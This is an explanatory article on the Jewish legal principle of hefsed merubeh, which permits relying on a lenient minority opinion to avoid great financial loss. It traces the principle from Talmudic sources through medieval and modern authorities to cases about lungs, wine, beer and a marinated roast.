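# Hefsed merubeh: relying on a lenient minority opinion in Jewish law when a strict ruling would cause great financial loss

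## The rule and its sources in the Talmud

*Hefsed merubeh*, Hebrew for "great loss", is a principle of halakha, or Jewish religious law. When authorities disagree about whether something is permitted, and a strict ruling would cause someone great financial loss, a rabbi may sometimes rely on a lenient opinion that he would not normally follow. Many of the cases concern food, because a strict ruling can force a family to throw away meat or wine.

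When a butcher opens an animal that a householder has slaughtered for meat, he may find an adhesion, a strand of tissue, on the lung. An adhesion may point to a perforated lung, which makes the animal a *tereifa*, an animal with a fatal defect that the Torah forbids Jews to eat. The sages of the Talmud and medieval authorities disagreed about adhesions, and because the doubt concerned a Torah prohibition, rabbis mostly ruled strictly. An owner who could sell the carcass to a non-Jew could recover some of its value. Where no such buyer existed, the owner lost the equivalent of one or several months' wages, which could threaten a poor family's survival. A Hebrew passage in *Individualized Halakha*, a collection of sources on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, attributes much of the difference in custom between countries to rabbis relying on the lenient view in places without buyers.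 The defect and the legal arguments were the same in both kinds of place, but a strict ruling cost the owner more where there were no buyers.

Rabbi Moses Isserles, whose sixteenth-century glosses adapted the standard code of Jewish law for Ashkenazi Jews, wrote that nobody should rely on a lesser authority against a greater one, even in pressing circumstances (*sha'at hadchak*), unless there is also a great loss. His gloss is among the sources that Yitzchak Berkovits assembled for students in *כללי הוראה ז. שעת הדחק וחומרות* ("Rules of ruling 7: pressing circumstances and stringencies"). Pressing circumstances is the older and wider category of need, and the Talmudic sources for the rule mostly concern it.

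### Doubt and disagreement in ordinary cases

A decisor (*posek*) is a rabbi qualified to answer practical questions of halakha, such as whether a particular chicken or barrel of wine is permitted. He first considers whether the possible prohibition comes from the Torah itself (a Torah prohibition) or from the Sages (a rabbinic prohibition). The Sages, the rabbis of roughly the first five centuries CE, added their own rules, often to keep people from coming close to breaking the Torah's.

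When two sages disagree and nobody can break the tie, the ruling depends on whether the prohibition comes from the Torah or from the rabbis. The Tosefta, a companion to the Mishnah (the law collection of about 200 CE on which the Talmud is built), preserves two versions of the rule, translated in Posen Library's *Tosefta on Biblical and Rabbinic Law*. Under the first, the questioner asks a third sage and, if there is none, follows the stricter of the two. Rabbi Joshua ben Korha instead says to follow the stricter view in matters of Torah law and the more lenient one in matters of rabbinic law. His version became the standard, and Isserles repeats it. The same passage forbids a person who has received a ruling from one sage to take the question to another, so an owner who faces a loss cannot then seek a more lenient rabbi.

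Isserles adds that the rule of leniency in rabbinic doubts holds only if the two disputants are equals. If one is greater, or if one stands against many, there is ordinarily no doubt to resolve, because the law follows the greater authority or the majority. The Talmud's sages derived majority rule from a phrase in Exodus 23:2, "incline after the majority". If five authorities forbid a dish on rabbinic grounds and one permits it, for example, the dish is forbidden, because the disagreement is not treated as a doubt. A minority opinion, meaning the view of one or a few authorities against a larger number, normally has no practical force, but the rule of great loss gives it some.

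### Why the rejected opinions survived

Mishnah Eduyot 1:5 explains why minority opinions were recorded even though the law follows the majority. In the version in Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot*, the reason is that a later court that finds the individual's words acceptable may rely on them. The passage adds that a court cannot annul a fellow court's ruling unless it is greater than that court in both wisdom and number. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5* interprets this to mean that a later court can overturn an earlier decision in either of two ways, by outranking the court that made it or by relying on a recorded minority opinion. The commentary concedes that the wording is cryptic and that others read it differently.

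That answer concerns a court that has come to prefer the minority view. The Tosefta gives a reason much closer to the rule of great loss. Rabbi Yehuda, a second-century sage, says there that the individual's view is recorded beside the majority's so that people may rely on it "if the times require it". By this reasoning, people in difficult times may rely on an individual sage's view without being persuaded that he was right.

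The sources attribute conflicting views to Rabbi Yehuda, though. One text has him defend keeping minority views in reserve, but in the next paragraph of the Mishnah, which *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 6* gives with a classic commentary, he offers nearly the opposite reason for recording them: if a man claims to hold a tradition, people can tell him that what he heard was a refuted opinion. Later commentators mostly cared more about the idea than about who had said it. The nineteenth-century scholar Israel Lipschitz, one of the commentators collected in the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals' *On How to Lean toward Leniency*, read the condition of need into the Mishnah as well. He explained its "may rely on" by a formula that recurs in the Talmud: Rabbi So-and-so is worthy to be relied upon in pressing circumstances.

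### Two stories in Niddah 9b

The main source for that formula is a page about menstrual impurity and food. Certain foods, such as the share of the crop that farmers gave to priests, had to stay ritually pure, and the touch of a menstruating woman made them impure. The Sages also decreed that a woman who finds blood counts as impure for the previous twenty-four hours, or back to her last self-examination if that was more recent, so one discovery could ruin a day's work. In a story from a few pages earlier, in the text on Sefaria, a maidservant of Rabban Gamliel finds blood after baking a batch of loaves, and he declares them all impure. When she tells him that she had examined herself between loaves, he rules that only the last one is impure.

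Some women were exempt from the retroactive decree. For them "her time is sufficient", meaning impurity starts when they see the blood and everything they touched earlier stays pure. According to Doron Kandov's *הסתמכות על דעת יחיד בשעת הדחק* ("Relying on an individual opinion in pressing circumstances"), the Sages gave this exemption to an elderly woman who had gone three cycles without bleeding, but Rabbi Eliezer gave it to any woman who had, regardless of age.

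Rabbi Eliezer had a precedent, which appears in the Talmud passage printed with a translation in Hadran's *נדה ט* ("Niddah 9"). A girl in the village of Hitlo stopped menstruating for three cycles and then bled, and the Sages ruled that her time was sufficient, as he would have. His colleagues answered that a ruling given in pressing circumstances proves nothing. The Talmud's editors record two explanations of what those circumstances were. Either it was a time of famine, or the girl had handled a large number of pure items, which the Sages feared would be lost. The second explanation comes closest in these stories to the later rule, since it makes a loss of goods, with no danger to anyone's life, a sufficient reason for a lenient ruling. The colleagues' reply also means that such rulings bind nobody in an ordinary case.

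The second story concerns the same legal question. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi, the compiler of the Mishnah, ruled in accordance with Rabbi Eliezer. "After he remembered", he said that Rabbi Eliezer was worthy to rely upon in pressing circumstances. The editors ask what he had remembered. It could not have been that the law was decided against Rabbi Eliezer, they reason, because then nobody could act on his view, even in pressing circumstances. They conclude that the law had not been decided for either side, and that Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi had thought only one sage opposed Rabbi Eliezer, then remembered that several did. Ordinarily he would have had to follow them, but given the need, he let his ruling stand.

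This exchange sets two conditions for relying on a minority opinion. First, there must be a need, although the report does not specify what it was on that occasion. Second, the dispute must be unsettled. Once the law has been declared to follow one side (*itmar hilkheta*, "settled law"), no need, however great, justifies relying on the other. On the plain reading, being outnumbered does not by itself settle a dispute, since Rabbi Eliezer was outnumbered throughout and the editors' solution would otherwise fail. Later authorities disagree about how much counts as settled.

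### A lamp and a late prayer

The same formula appears elsewhere in the Talmud for other kinds of need. In Shabbat 45a, students ask Rav, a third-century Babylonian sage, whether one may move a Hanukkah lamp on the Sabbath to hide it from the *habarei*, Zoroastrian priests who prohibited fires on certain days. He allows it. This seems to contradict his own position, since he followed Rabbi Yehuda, who held that an object one may not move when the Sabbath begins stays off limits until it ends. Rabbi Shimon allowed a person to move the object once the reason for the restriction had gone. According to Hadran's *Shabbat 45*, when the students asked Rav whether his permission was the law, he replied only that Rabbi Shimon was worthy to rely upon in pressing circumstances. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, says the pressing circumstance was danger, and infers that without it one may not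 move the lamp.

Berakhot 9a describes a milder emergency, in which two sages got drunk at the wedding of Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi's son and slept past dawn without reciting the evening Shema, a declaration of faith that Jews say every night and morning. Rabbi Shimon had taught, in Rabbi Akiva's name, that a person can still fulfil the night's duty between dawn and sunrise. Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi told the two that Rabbi Shimon was "worthy to rely upon" in such circumstances, in the words of Hadran's *Berakhot 9*. According to the outline of the passage on Dafyomi.co.il, a study site, another sage was reported to hold that the law simply follows Rabbi Shimon, but Rabbi Yitzhak bar Yosef explained that this sage had only inferred it from the story of the wedding guests. Rabbi Eliezer had drawn the same kind of inference from the case of the girl of Hitlo.

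Financial loss appears only in one of the two explanations of what happened in Hitlo. In the other two stories, Rav's students risked a clash with hostile priests, and the wedding guests had missed a commandment through their own drinking. In the thirteenth century, Rabbi Solomon ibn Adret of Barcelona, known as the Rashba, went from the Hitlo explanation to a general rule about great loss. In a responsum that Kandov quotes, he forbids relying on one authority against many except in pressing circumstances that involve "great loss and the like", and he gives the first chapter of Niddah as his source.

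### "The Torah spares the money of Israel"

Another Talmudic idea concerns money directly, so at first it seems a better foundation for the rule. The Temple's shewbread, twelve loaves that the priests set out fresh every week, required a large amount of fine flour. A teaching in Menachot 76b allows the Temple to buy wheat for the shewbread, which was cheaper, and sift it, instead of buying ready-made flour as it had to for other meal offerings. Rabbi Elazar explains that the Torah spares the money of Israel. Dafyomi.co.il's *The Torah Is Concerned for the Money of Yisrael* reports that the proof is a verse in Numbers 20, in which God has Moses bring water from the rock for both the people and their animals.

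Rabbi Shimon ben Tzemach Duran (the Tashbetz), a North African authority of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, suggested that this principle is the source of the rule that one may rely on a minority opinion in cases of great loss. *Loss Prevention* (Greenwald, 2022), a short lecture on the verse about the rock, reports his suggestion. The suggestion is appealing because it would explain why property counts in a religious ruling at all. The difficulty is that in one passage a leading sage tried to use the principle this way and met opposition.

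The passage, Chullin 49b (full text on Sefaria), again concerns a possible *tereifa*, here an animal with a hole in an organ covered by fat. Fat can plug such a hole. Rav held that only fat Jews may eat makes an effective seal, so an animal with a hole under forbidden fat is a *tereifa*. Rav Sheshet held that both kinds of fat seal. When an animal with a hole under forbidden fat came before Rava, a fourth-century sage, he saw no reason for concern. He argued that Rav Sheshet permits it and, furthermore, that the Torah spares the money of Israel. Rav Pappa objected that Rava should not bring up money when Rav forbids the animal and the prohibition comes from the Torah itself.

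In a second case, a jug maker named Manyumin had left a jug of honey uncovered, and a snake might have put venom in it. Rava again gave two grounds for permitting it: a mishna lists only wine, water and milk as liquids that become forbidden when left exposed, and the Torah spares the money of Israel. This time Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak objected that Rabbi Shimon forbids exposed honey and that lives are at risk. Rava argued that the law does not follow Rabbi Shimon, because sages used to pour exposed liquids into fish brine, which Rabbi Shimon also thought snakes would drink from. Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak still held that exposed honey is forbidden, because a second sage agreed with Rabbi Shimon about honey.

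In both cases Rava names a lenient authority first and cites money only as a further reason. The great-loss rule has a similar structure, which makes the objections even more awkward for the Tashbetz. Medieval authorities sided with the objectors, at least about the fat. According to the Steinsaltz Center's *Chullin Daf 49b*, the Tosafot, the commentaries of Rashi's successors in France and Germany, state that the law follows Rav Pappa. They suggest that Rava probably changed his mind, because he later passes on a teaching that one of two neighbouring fats seals and the other does not. The Rashba similarly concluded that Rava must have conceded, because he gave Rav Pappa no answer.

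Rav Pappa, however, objects only that Rava used the principle against a Torah prohibition. The retroactive impurity in Niddah 9b was a rabbinic decree, so the two pages are consistent if concern for property can decide a dispute over a rabbinic rule but not one over a Torah rule. On that reading, the Tashbetz may be right about the source, but the rule would not apply to the butcher's lung. Whether it does became one of the main disputes among later authorities.

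### Losses exempted from the start

In the shewbread case, unlike the others, the law itself allowed people to buy the wheat. No authority had forbidden it, and nobody needed to rely on a minority opinion.

Leviticus 14 has another example. When a suspicious discolouration appears on the wall of a house, the owner empties the house before the priest inspects it, because everything inside becomes impure once the priest pronounces the house afflicted. Rabbi Meir, in a text in Hadran's *Religious Materialism* (2025), asks which goods this protects. Wood, cloth and metal can be purified by immersion, so only earthenware is at risk, even the owner's small jug and bucket. The Geonim, who headed the Babylonian academies after the Talmud's close, also cited the Torah's care for property when they set a standard for slaughtering dangerously sick animals. They accepted slight movements as proof that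 a Jew's animal was still alive at slaughter, but required that a non-Jew's animal had walked.

An exemption of this kind applies to everyone it describes. It does not depend on a dissenting opinion or, as the cases of the cruse and bucket show, on a large loss. Under the great-loss rule, by contrast, the strict ruling remains the ordinary law. An owner may rely on a lenient opinion only if a real authority held it and the decisor finds that this owner's loss is heavy enough.

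The case of the girl of Hitlo could fit either side of this distinction. Retroactive impurity was the Sages' own decree, and they may simply have declined to apply it where it would have destroyed so much food, without relying on Rabbi Eliezer. His colleagues' reply, that pressing circumstances prove nothing, fits either reading. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi's case is clearer, because he named the man he was relying on and knew that the majority disagreed.

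## Which lenient opinions count, and against which prohibitions

The Rashba set the terms on which later rabbis could do what Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi had done. In his responsum (usually numbered 1:253, though Kandov prints 1:153), he first forbids anyone, even in pressing circumstances, to call a sage "worthy to rely upon" when the sage's opponent is greater in wisdom and number. He then turns to cases of one authority against many, where he makes an exception for great loss "and the like".

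The Rashba's condition is stricter than the Talmudic formula, which required only pressing circumstances. The words "and the like" allow for other serious needs, presumably including the danger that Rav's students faced over the Hanukkah lamp.

Isserles states his version of the rule in a gloss to Choshen Mishpat 25:2, a passage about judges who choose the wrong side of a dispute. He warns a judge not to follow whichever authority he pleases. Only a distinguished scholar who can prove his choice may pick a side. Everyone else must follow the ordinary rules for disputes, to which great loss is an exception. Before using the exception, a rabbi has to consider the standing of the lenient authority, whether the law is already settled against him, and whether the prohibition comes from the Torah or from the Sages. Later authorities disagreed about all three.

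### Outnumbered or outranked

A lone authority may be the best scholar in the dispute, so counting opinions and comparing scholars can give different answers. *הלכה כרבים* ("The law follows the many"), a Hebrew study sheet from 2012, explains an example from the Talmud (Yevamot 14a). The school of Hillel had more members, but the school of Shammai was sharper. The Babylonian sages Rav and Samuel disagreed about whether the school of Shammai had acted on its own rulings. On one explanation, they disagreed because one thought that the larger side always wins, and the other that numbers decide only between sides of equal ability.

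The Rashba discusses both a lesser scholar against a greater one and one authority against many, but he states his exception for great loss only at the end, after the second case. According to Berkovits, Rabbi Joel Sirkis (1561–1640), a Polish authority known as the Bach, inferred from this placement that great loss allows a rabbi to rely on one authority against many, but never on a lesser scholar against a greater one. Isserles attached the exception to the lesser scholar, then added that "likewise", when one authority stands against many, people follow the many everywhere. Read alone, that statement would rule out relying on the lone authority, which the Rashba allowed, but Berkovits summarises Isserles as permitting reliance on both. Rabbi Solomon Duran, the son of the Tashbetz, had already read the Rashba's exception as covering both cases.

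Suppose one respected authority permits a barrel of wine, while five of his equals forbid it under a rabbinic rule. If the loss would be great, the Bach and Isserles, as Berkovits reads him, both let the owner's rabbi rely on the lenient opinion. If instead a minor scholar permits the wine and a leading authority forbids it, only Isserles lets the rabbi rely on the lenient opinion. The Bach's position is closer to the Talmudic source, since the only disadvantage Niddah 9b reports for Rabbi Eliezer is that several colleagues disagreed with him.

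Isserles also explains that authorities who forbid something for different reasons still count together as a majority, so a rabbi cannot dismiss them just because their reasons differ.

### What settles a dispute

No one may rely on an opinion once the law is settled against it, however great the need, so which opinions remain available depends on what counts as settled. If majority rule alone settled every dispute between one sage and many, almost no lone opinions would be left to rely on.

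Rabbi Isaac ben Moses of Vienna, a thirteenth-century authority known by the title of his book, *Or Zarua*, ruled out a lenient opinion only if the Talmud explicitly decided against it. His case concerned the festival of Sukkot, when Jews recite a blessing over a palm branch and a citron. The Sages disqualified a dry palm branch, but Rabbi Yehuda accepted it. The law follows the Sages, who were the majority and whose view the Mishnah gives anonymously, normally a sign that it is the law. Yet in a passage that Kandov quotes, the Or Zarua let a person who could find nothing better say the blessing over a dry branch or even a rotten citron, because the Talmud never explicitly says that the law does not follow Rabbi Yehuda.

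Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Chazon Ish, thought that general rules of decision also settle disputes. The Talmud has many of these rules, including that the law follows Rav in ritual matters and Rabbi Yehuda against Rabbi Meir. The Chazon Ish counted "the law follows the many" among them. To explain how Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi could still have relied on Rabbi Eliezer, who was outnumbered, he said that Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi's teachers had been unsure which side was right and had left the question open. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi could therefore be strict in ordinary times, out of regard for the majority, and lenient in an emergency.

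The Talmudic passage mentions no uncertain teachers. The Rashba's responsum is a further problem for this reading, because it permits reliance on one authority against many when the loss is great, without requiring that earlier authorities were undecided. The Chazon Ish saw this difficulty and proposed adding words to the Rashba's text to limit the exception to disputes in which the law had not been stated for either side. Isserles knew the rule without those words, and several later authorities side with the Or Zarua, whose reading is more natural and needs no emendation.

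The Chazon Ish applied the same standard to disputes after the Talmud. He considered a question settled when most decisors agreed on it, or when later authorities sided with the *Shulchan Arukh*, the sixteenth-century code by Rabbi Joseph Karo that Isserles glossed. For example, two medieval authorities held that the sabbatical year, when the Torah requires farmland in the Land of Israel to rest, is no longer binding even by rabbinic law, but most held that rabbinic law still requires it. The Chazon Ish refused to give the two lenient opinions any weight. Rabbi Ovadia Yosef, a leading Sephardi authority of the twentieth century, thought there was room in principle to rely on those two alone to permit farm work, although in practice he preferred the established method of selling the land to a non-Jew.

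Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi (1660–1718), known as the Chakham Tzvi, did not think that Karo's code settled disputes. In one case, a scholar's wife had died and a festival followed. Mourners may not study Torah, and Karo ruled that private mourning continues during a festival, while Maimonides had ruled that it does not. The Chakham Tzvi let the scholar rely on Maimonides because the loss of study time made the need pressing. He argued that later authorities had rejected many of Karo's rulings, and that Karo had rejected Maimonides' view only because many others disagreed with it. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein (1895–1986), a leading American authority, reached a similar conclusion. According to Berkovits's summary of his responsum, only a direct ruling on a question settles the law. Karo's code rests on choosing between earlier opinions, so a rabbi may still rely on the opinion that Karo passed over.

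The Bach seems to have been stricter. When the loss was great, he allowed people to rely on a lenient view that the code records as "some say", because recording two views leaves the question open. Kandov infers that where Karo and Isserles agree, the Bach would have considered the question settled.

### Torah prohibitions

The Bach was more lenient, and thought that great loss could justify relying on a lone authority even for something the Torah itself forbids. Rabbi Shabbetai HaCohen (1621–1661), known as the Shach, rejected this in an essay that Berkovits includes among his sources. He argued that the Torah commands us to follow the majority, and that a person's loss cannot cancel a command of the Torah. Courts decide by majority vote even when they put people to death, confiscate and destroy property, or condemn an entire city for idolatry, and the Shach wrote that there is no greater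 loss than that.

He also pointed out that the Rashba's proof comes from Niddah 9b, where the prohibition was a rabbinic decree. He explained that the Sages who made such a decree could also let people rely on a lone opinion when obeying it would cost too much, but they could not relax the Torah's own prohibitions.

The comparison with executions is weaker than it looks, because judges in a capital case decide what happens to the accused, while the owner of a doubtful barrel is asking which of several scholars he may follow. A rule that excused great loss would also make it impossible to carry out any serious sentence. But the argument still shows that great loss alone cannot suspend majority rule, so anyone who extends the leniency to Torah law needs a further reason.

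Medieval authorities had already disagreed about this. The Tashbetz allowed reliance on a lone opinion only in disputes among post-Talmudic authorities over rabbinic matters. His son Solomon reported that Rabbi Nissim of Girona held the same view, but Solomon thought the Rashba's responsum implied the rule covered Torah law as well.

### Beer from new grain

This became a practical question for whole communities because of beer. Leviticus 23:14 forbids eating new grain until the day of the *omer*, a barley offering that the Temple priests brought on the second day of Passover, and describes this as a law "in all your dwellings". That day permits only grain that has already taken root, so grain that takes root later stays forbidden until the next year's date. Farmers in the Land of Israel sow in early winter, so the law is easy to keep there. Peninei Halakha's *Ḥadash in the Diaspora* explains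 that farmers in northern Europe often sowed barley and oats too late to meet the date, and Jews there depended on beer made from both grains.

Earlier rabbis had permitted grain of unknown age because of a double doubt. It might be last year's, and if it was this year's, it might have taken root in time. Where people knew the grain was late, some rabbis avoided rebuking them, on the principle that it is better for people to sin unknowingly than deliberately. Rabbi David HaLevi Segal (1586–1667), known as the Taz, found this justification inadequate because nearly all the scholars, who knew the law, also drank beer made from such grain.

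The Taz gives his alternative in his commentary on Yoreh De'ah 293:4, in the collection *איסור חדש בחוץ לארץ* ("The prohibition of new grain outside the Land of Israel"). In the Mishnah, an anonymous first opinion applies the prohibition only in the Land, and Rabbi Eliezer applies it everywhere. An anonymous opinion of this kind represents the majority, so it would normally prevail. Medieval authorities followed Rabbi Eliezer because another tractate states his view anonymously. But an anonymous ruling loses its force if a dispute on the same point comes after it, and nobody knows which tractate came first. The Taz concluded that the Talmud did not explicitly decide the question, and that those authorities had ruled strictly because they were uncertain. He therefore allowed Jews in cold countries, where "a person's life truly depends on it", to rely on the first opinion and drink the beer.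 He thought the earlier authorities would have agreed, because they had lived in warm countries where the prohibition was no hardship.

The Shach refused to permit the beer because he did not accept the leniency for Torah prohibitions. Rabbi Elijah of Vilna, the eighteenth-century scholar known as the Vilna Gaon, objected that Menachot 68b had already settled the law, since the sages of Rav Ashi's academy and, later, Ravina's father treat the prohibition outside the Land as Torah law there. The Or Zarua had answered this argument centuries earlier, noting that two other sages in the same passage treat the prohibition as rabbinic, and that the Talmud elsewhere declines to rely on the members of Rav Ashi's academy because they sometimes made mistakes.

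The Or Zarua is often cited as a precedent for the Taz, but he permitted less. He thought that the prohibition outside the Land was rabbinic, and he allowed people to buy grain of unknown age from non-Jews. Jews who sowed their own fields after Passover still had to wait for the next year's date. By the Taz's reasoning, even their grain would be permitted in an emergency. The Bach, the Taz's father-in-law, also permitted the beer, but he argued that the prohibition covers only grain that belongs to Jews, so beer made from a non-Jew's grain is permitted even without an emergency. The Taz rejected his proofs.

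According to Peninei Halakha, the overwhelming majority of medieval authorities considered the prohibition outside the Land to be Torah law, and the later rabbis who permitted the beer knew this. The lenient side gained some support in the nineteenth century, when the *Or Zarua* was printed. Rabbi Yechiel Michel Epstein, the author of a major code, wrote that the scholars who had laboured to justify the beer would not have needed such long arguments if they had seen the book. A rule in Isserles's gloss covers a similar situation. Later authorities normally prevail over earlier ones, but a rabbi need not follow them against a newly found responsum of the Geonim, because they might have changed their minds if they had seen it.

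The Taz applies the leniency to Torah law, and the Shach confines it to rabbinic law, as the Taz's text, which permits the beer, and the Shach's essay show. Daniel Sperber's article for the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals reverses these two main positions in the dispute.

### Does a majority on paper count?

Rabbi Abraham Isaac Kook (1865–1935), the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Palestine under the British Mandate, answered the Shach in his introduction to a book on the sabbatical year. As Kandov explains, Kook thought that the Torah's command to follow the majority applies only to judges who sit together and debate. A rabbi may find in his books that ten authorities from different centuries forbid something and two permit it, but the two sides never heard each other's arguments, and some of them might have changed their minds if they had. Kook therefore considered following the ten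 only a rabbinic rule, even when the subject is a Torah prohibition. He could then use the Shach's own explanation that the Sages, having made the rule, could also suspend it in an emergency.

Kook's answer about Niddah 9b is weaker. He accepted that the case was rabbinic, but noted that when Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi called Rabbi Eliezer worthy to rely upon, he did not limit the statement to rabbinic law. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi was ruling on a rabbinic decree, however, so he had no reason to add that limit.

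The argument about majorities also has a gap. Even if the majority does not bind the rabbi, the ordinary rule is to be strict when a Torah prohibition is disputed. Rabbi Yitzhak Shilat, a scholar of Kook's rulings, tries to fill the gap by distinguishing a dispute from a doubt. Someone who cannot tell whether a piece of meat is kosher is in doubt, but each sage in a dispute gives his ruling as certain, and the Torah allows a person to ask one sage and follow him. On this account, the Sages required strictness in disputes over Torah law only to stop people from shopping for lenient rulings, and they did not insist on it in an emergency.

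Kook took his point about judges from Rabbi Moses ibn Habib, a seventeenth-century authority in Jerusalem, but ibn Habib would not apply it to Torah prohibitions. He wrote that his generation were "orphans of orphans", with no power to follow a lenient minority on such prohibitions, even when there were both pressing circumstances and great loss. He allowed this in rabbinic matters.

### A proposal to renew the Temple service

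In 2025 Rabbi Avraham Nachshon proposed relying on lone opinions in Torah law to overcome several unresolved legal obstacles to renewing the Temple service. He acknowledged that nobody had suggested this before and asked other scholars for their views. He argued that if rabbis had relied on rejected opinions so that people could drink beer, they could surely do so to end more than 1,900 years without the daily sacrifice.

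He also cited a case about a priest's wife. A childless widow needs a release from her late husband's brother before she can remarry, and a woman released this way may not marry a priest. If a widow's newborn child dies within thirty days, it is uncertain whether she counts as childless, and she normally needs the release. But if she is already betrothed to a priest, the Talmud's sages waive it, relying on the opinion that she is not childless.

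A critic replied in 2026 that most medieval authorities allow reliance on a lone opinion only in rabbinic law. The Tosafot explain the case of the priest's wife differently. They hold that the law follows the lenient view and that the release is an added stringency, which the Sages dropped when it would have broken up a marriage. The critic gave a similar answer about the wedding guests who recited the evening Shema after dawn. Reciting it is a Torah commandment, but Karo held that the Torah let the Sages define its hours, and they had set a later limit for emergencies, so the guests were still within the Torah's time.

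The critic also argued that Isserles's exception must concern rabbinic law. In a dispute over Torah law, Isserles requires strictness even when the two sides are equal, so he would have had no reason to add that a lesser scholar cannot outweigh a greater one. That warning is needed only where leniency is the normal result. The critic conceded that the Or Zarua seems to accept the principle for Torah law. But in the case of new grain, the Or Zarua had many sages on his side and permitted only grain of doubtful age, which is much less than Nachshon would need for the sacrifices.

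## How large a loss must be, and how cases are decided

An animal's brain has two membranes, and some authorities forbid the animal even if only the outer one has a hole. Isserles tells rabbis to follow those authorities unless the loss would be great. The *Pitchei Teshuvah*, a nineteenth-century digest of responsa printed alongside Karo's code, discusses how much money counts as a great loss (Yoreh De'ah 31:2). The passage, which Berkovits includes among his sources, reports two answers.

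*Nachalat Shiva*, a seventeenth-century work by Rabbi Samuel HaLevi, defines a great loss as one that exceeds one sixth of the capital. Talmudic law uses the same fraction for overcharging, where a buyer who paid more than a sixth above the fair price can cancel the sale.

*Har HaCarmel*, a later collection of responsa, rejects a threshold of one sixth of the goods' value. Under that rule, goods worth 6 gold coins would be permitted if the owner stood to lose slightly more than 1, but goods worth 600 would be forbidden even if the owner stood to lose 99, because a sixth of 600 is 100. *Har HaCarmel* says this would turn the words of the Sages into a joke. It concludes that no fixed amount exists. The decisor has to judge by the time and by the person who bears the loss, and a loss counts as great if it is great for that person.

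The objection takes "capital" to mean the value of the goods. If it meant the owner's whole fortune, the fraction would already adjust for wealth, and losing one coin out of six would be serious. On the first reading, the fraction matters mainly when the owner can recover part of the goods' value. If a barrel of wine normally sells for 12 coins but a non-Jewish buyer pays only 10, the owner loses exactly a sixth, which falls just short of a great loss. If nobody will buy a forbidden chicken, the owner loses its full value, so even one cheap chicken would count as a great loss.

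Under the fraction, two rabbis who know the same prices will reach the same ruling, and an owner can work out the answer before asking. The fraction also protects a rabbi from a rich questioner who pleads hardship, but it doesn't account for what the money means to the owner. *Har HaCarmel*'s measure does, but a rabbi who uses it has to know something about each owner's finances, and may forbid a merchant's barrel and permit a poor neighbour's identical one on the same day. Rabbi Judah Mintz, a fifteenth-century authority in Padua, had a partial remedy for the confusion such differing rulings can cause. According to Berkovits, he required a rabbi who is lenient because of great loss to tell the questioner so, since the questioner might otherwise wonder why the same rabbi forbids the same thing on another day.

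### Wine poured in a stream

Jewish law forbids drinking wine that a non-Jew has handled. The Sages feared that he might have dedicated it to an idol, and they originally prohibited any benefit from it, including selling it. Suppose a Jewish dealer pours permitted wine from a barrel into a customer's vessel that still holds some forbidden wine. If the stream counts as connecting the two, all the wine left in the barrel is forbidden.

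Dafyomi.co.il's *Is Nitzok Considered Connected?* traces the Talmudic dispute to a mishna about ritual purity, which says that a stream does not connect two bodies of liquid but a pool does. Rav Huna ruled that a stream does connect forbidden wine. Rav Nachman objected that if Rav Huna had inferred this from the mishna by assuming that wine follows the opposite rule, he would also have to say that a pool does not connect forbidden wine. Rabbeinu Tam, Rashi's grandson and the leading Tosafist, thought that Rav Huna had no other basis for his ruling and had withdrawn it. As further evidence, he noted that Rav Huna's son drank from a vessel with several spouts, which a non-Jew could drink from at the same time. Rashi, the Geonim and the eleventh-century codifier Isaac Alfasi all ruled that a stream connects.

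Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg, the leading German authority of the thirteenth century, permitted the wine if the loss was great and forbade it if small. A Hebrew commentary on Sefaria explains that he was unsure which side the law followed. Karo adopted the same distinction and gave a barrel as his example of a great loss. Isserles added that the amount of wine in the barrel makes no difference, and that wine in a jug or a cup is always a small loss.

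A rabbi can apply the container measure at a glance, without calculating a fraction or asking about prices or the owner's income. But it can be as arbitrary as the fixed fraction, since a nearly empty barrel may hold less wine than a full jug.

Medieval authorities came to allow Jews to benefit from wine that non-Jews of their own time had touched, because they did not think these non-Jews poured libations to idols. An owner who could not drink the wine could now sell it. *Sefer HaTerumah*, a French code from around 1200, therefore held that even a large barrel is only a small loss if the owner can sell it to a non-Jew at a somewhat lower price. It does not specify how far the price may fall before the loss becomes great, though a fixed fraction could set that limit.

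Rabbi Israel Isserlein, who wrote *Terumat HaDeshen* in the fifteenth century, repeated this limit but added that perhaps it did not apply to wine, since authorities of his time were lenient about wine in several other ways. Isserles made this suggestion the rule. Wine in a barrel counts as a great loss even if the owner could sell it to a non-Jew. For all other prohibitions, the loss is great only if the owner would still lose heavily after selling.

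### The marinated roast

A recent household case involving the wine rule concerned a much smaller loss. A man had marinated a four-pound roast in wine for his Sabbath meal, then realised that the bottle had stood open while a non-Jewish babysitter was in the house. Rabbi Dov Linzer, who heads a New York rabbinical school, permitted the roast. Rabbi Aryeh Klapper disputed his reasoning in an essay for the Center for Modern Torah Leadership.

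Linzer reasoned that the babysitter could not have put a finger down the neck of the bottle, so the only concern was that she had poured from it. The wine she poured out would be forbidden, but the wine left in the bottle, which went into the marinade, would be forbidden only because the stream had connected it to what she poured. Isserles sets that concern aside when the loss is great, and Linzer thought a four-pound roast for the Sabbath "should definitely qualify" as a great loss. He also relied on the Shach, who permits wine that a non-Jew has poured but not touched even when the loss is small.

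Klapper first objected that Linzer had to consider that the non-Jew might have drunk from the bottle, because when a non-Jew has been alone with wine, the law assumes she may have done anything she could have done with it. In that case neither of Linzer's arguments would help. Klapper also doubted that the roast was a great loss. He noted that Isserles goes by the size of the container, and inferred that the leniency was meant for wine merchants. Klapper asked whether the measure is objective or depends on the owner, and remarked that four pounds of meat is not a significant expense for many people in Riverdale, the neighbourhood involved.

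The three measures give different answers here. The roast would lose all its value, far more than a sixth, unless somebody bought it. Under *Har HaCarmel*'s measure, the answer depends on the family. Klapper lists questions a rabbi might ask, including how wealthy they are, what else they would eat and how often such accidents happen in their home. Under Isserles's measure, the loss of the wine, at least, was small because the wine was in a bottle. Klapper was unsure whether the wine leniency covers other food the wine has touched.

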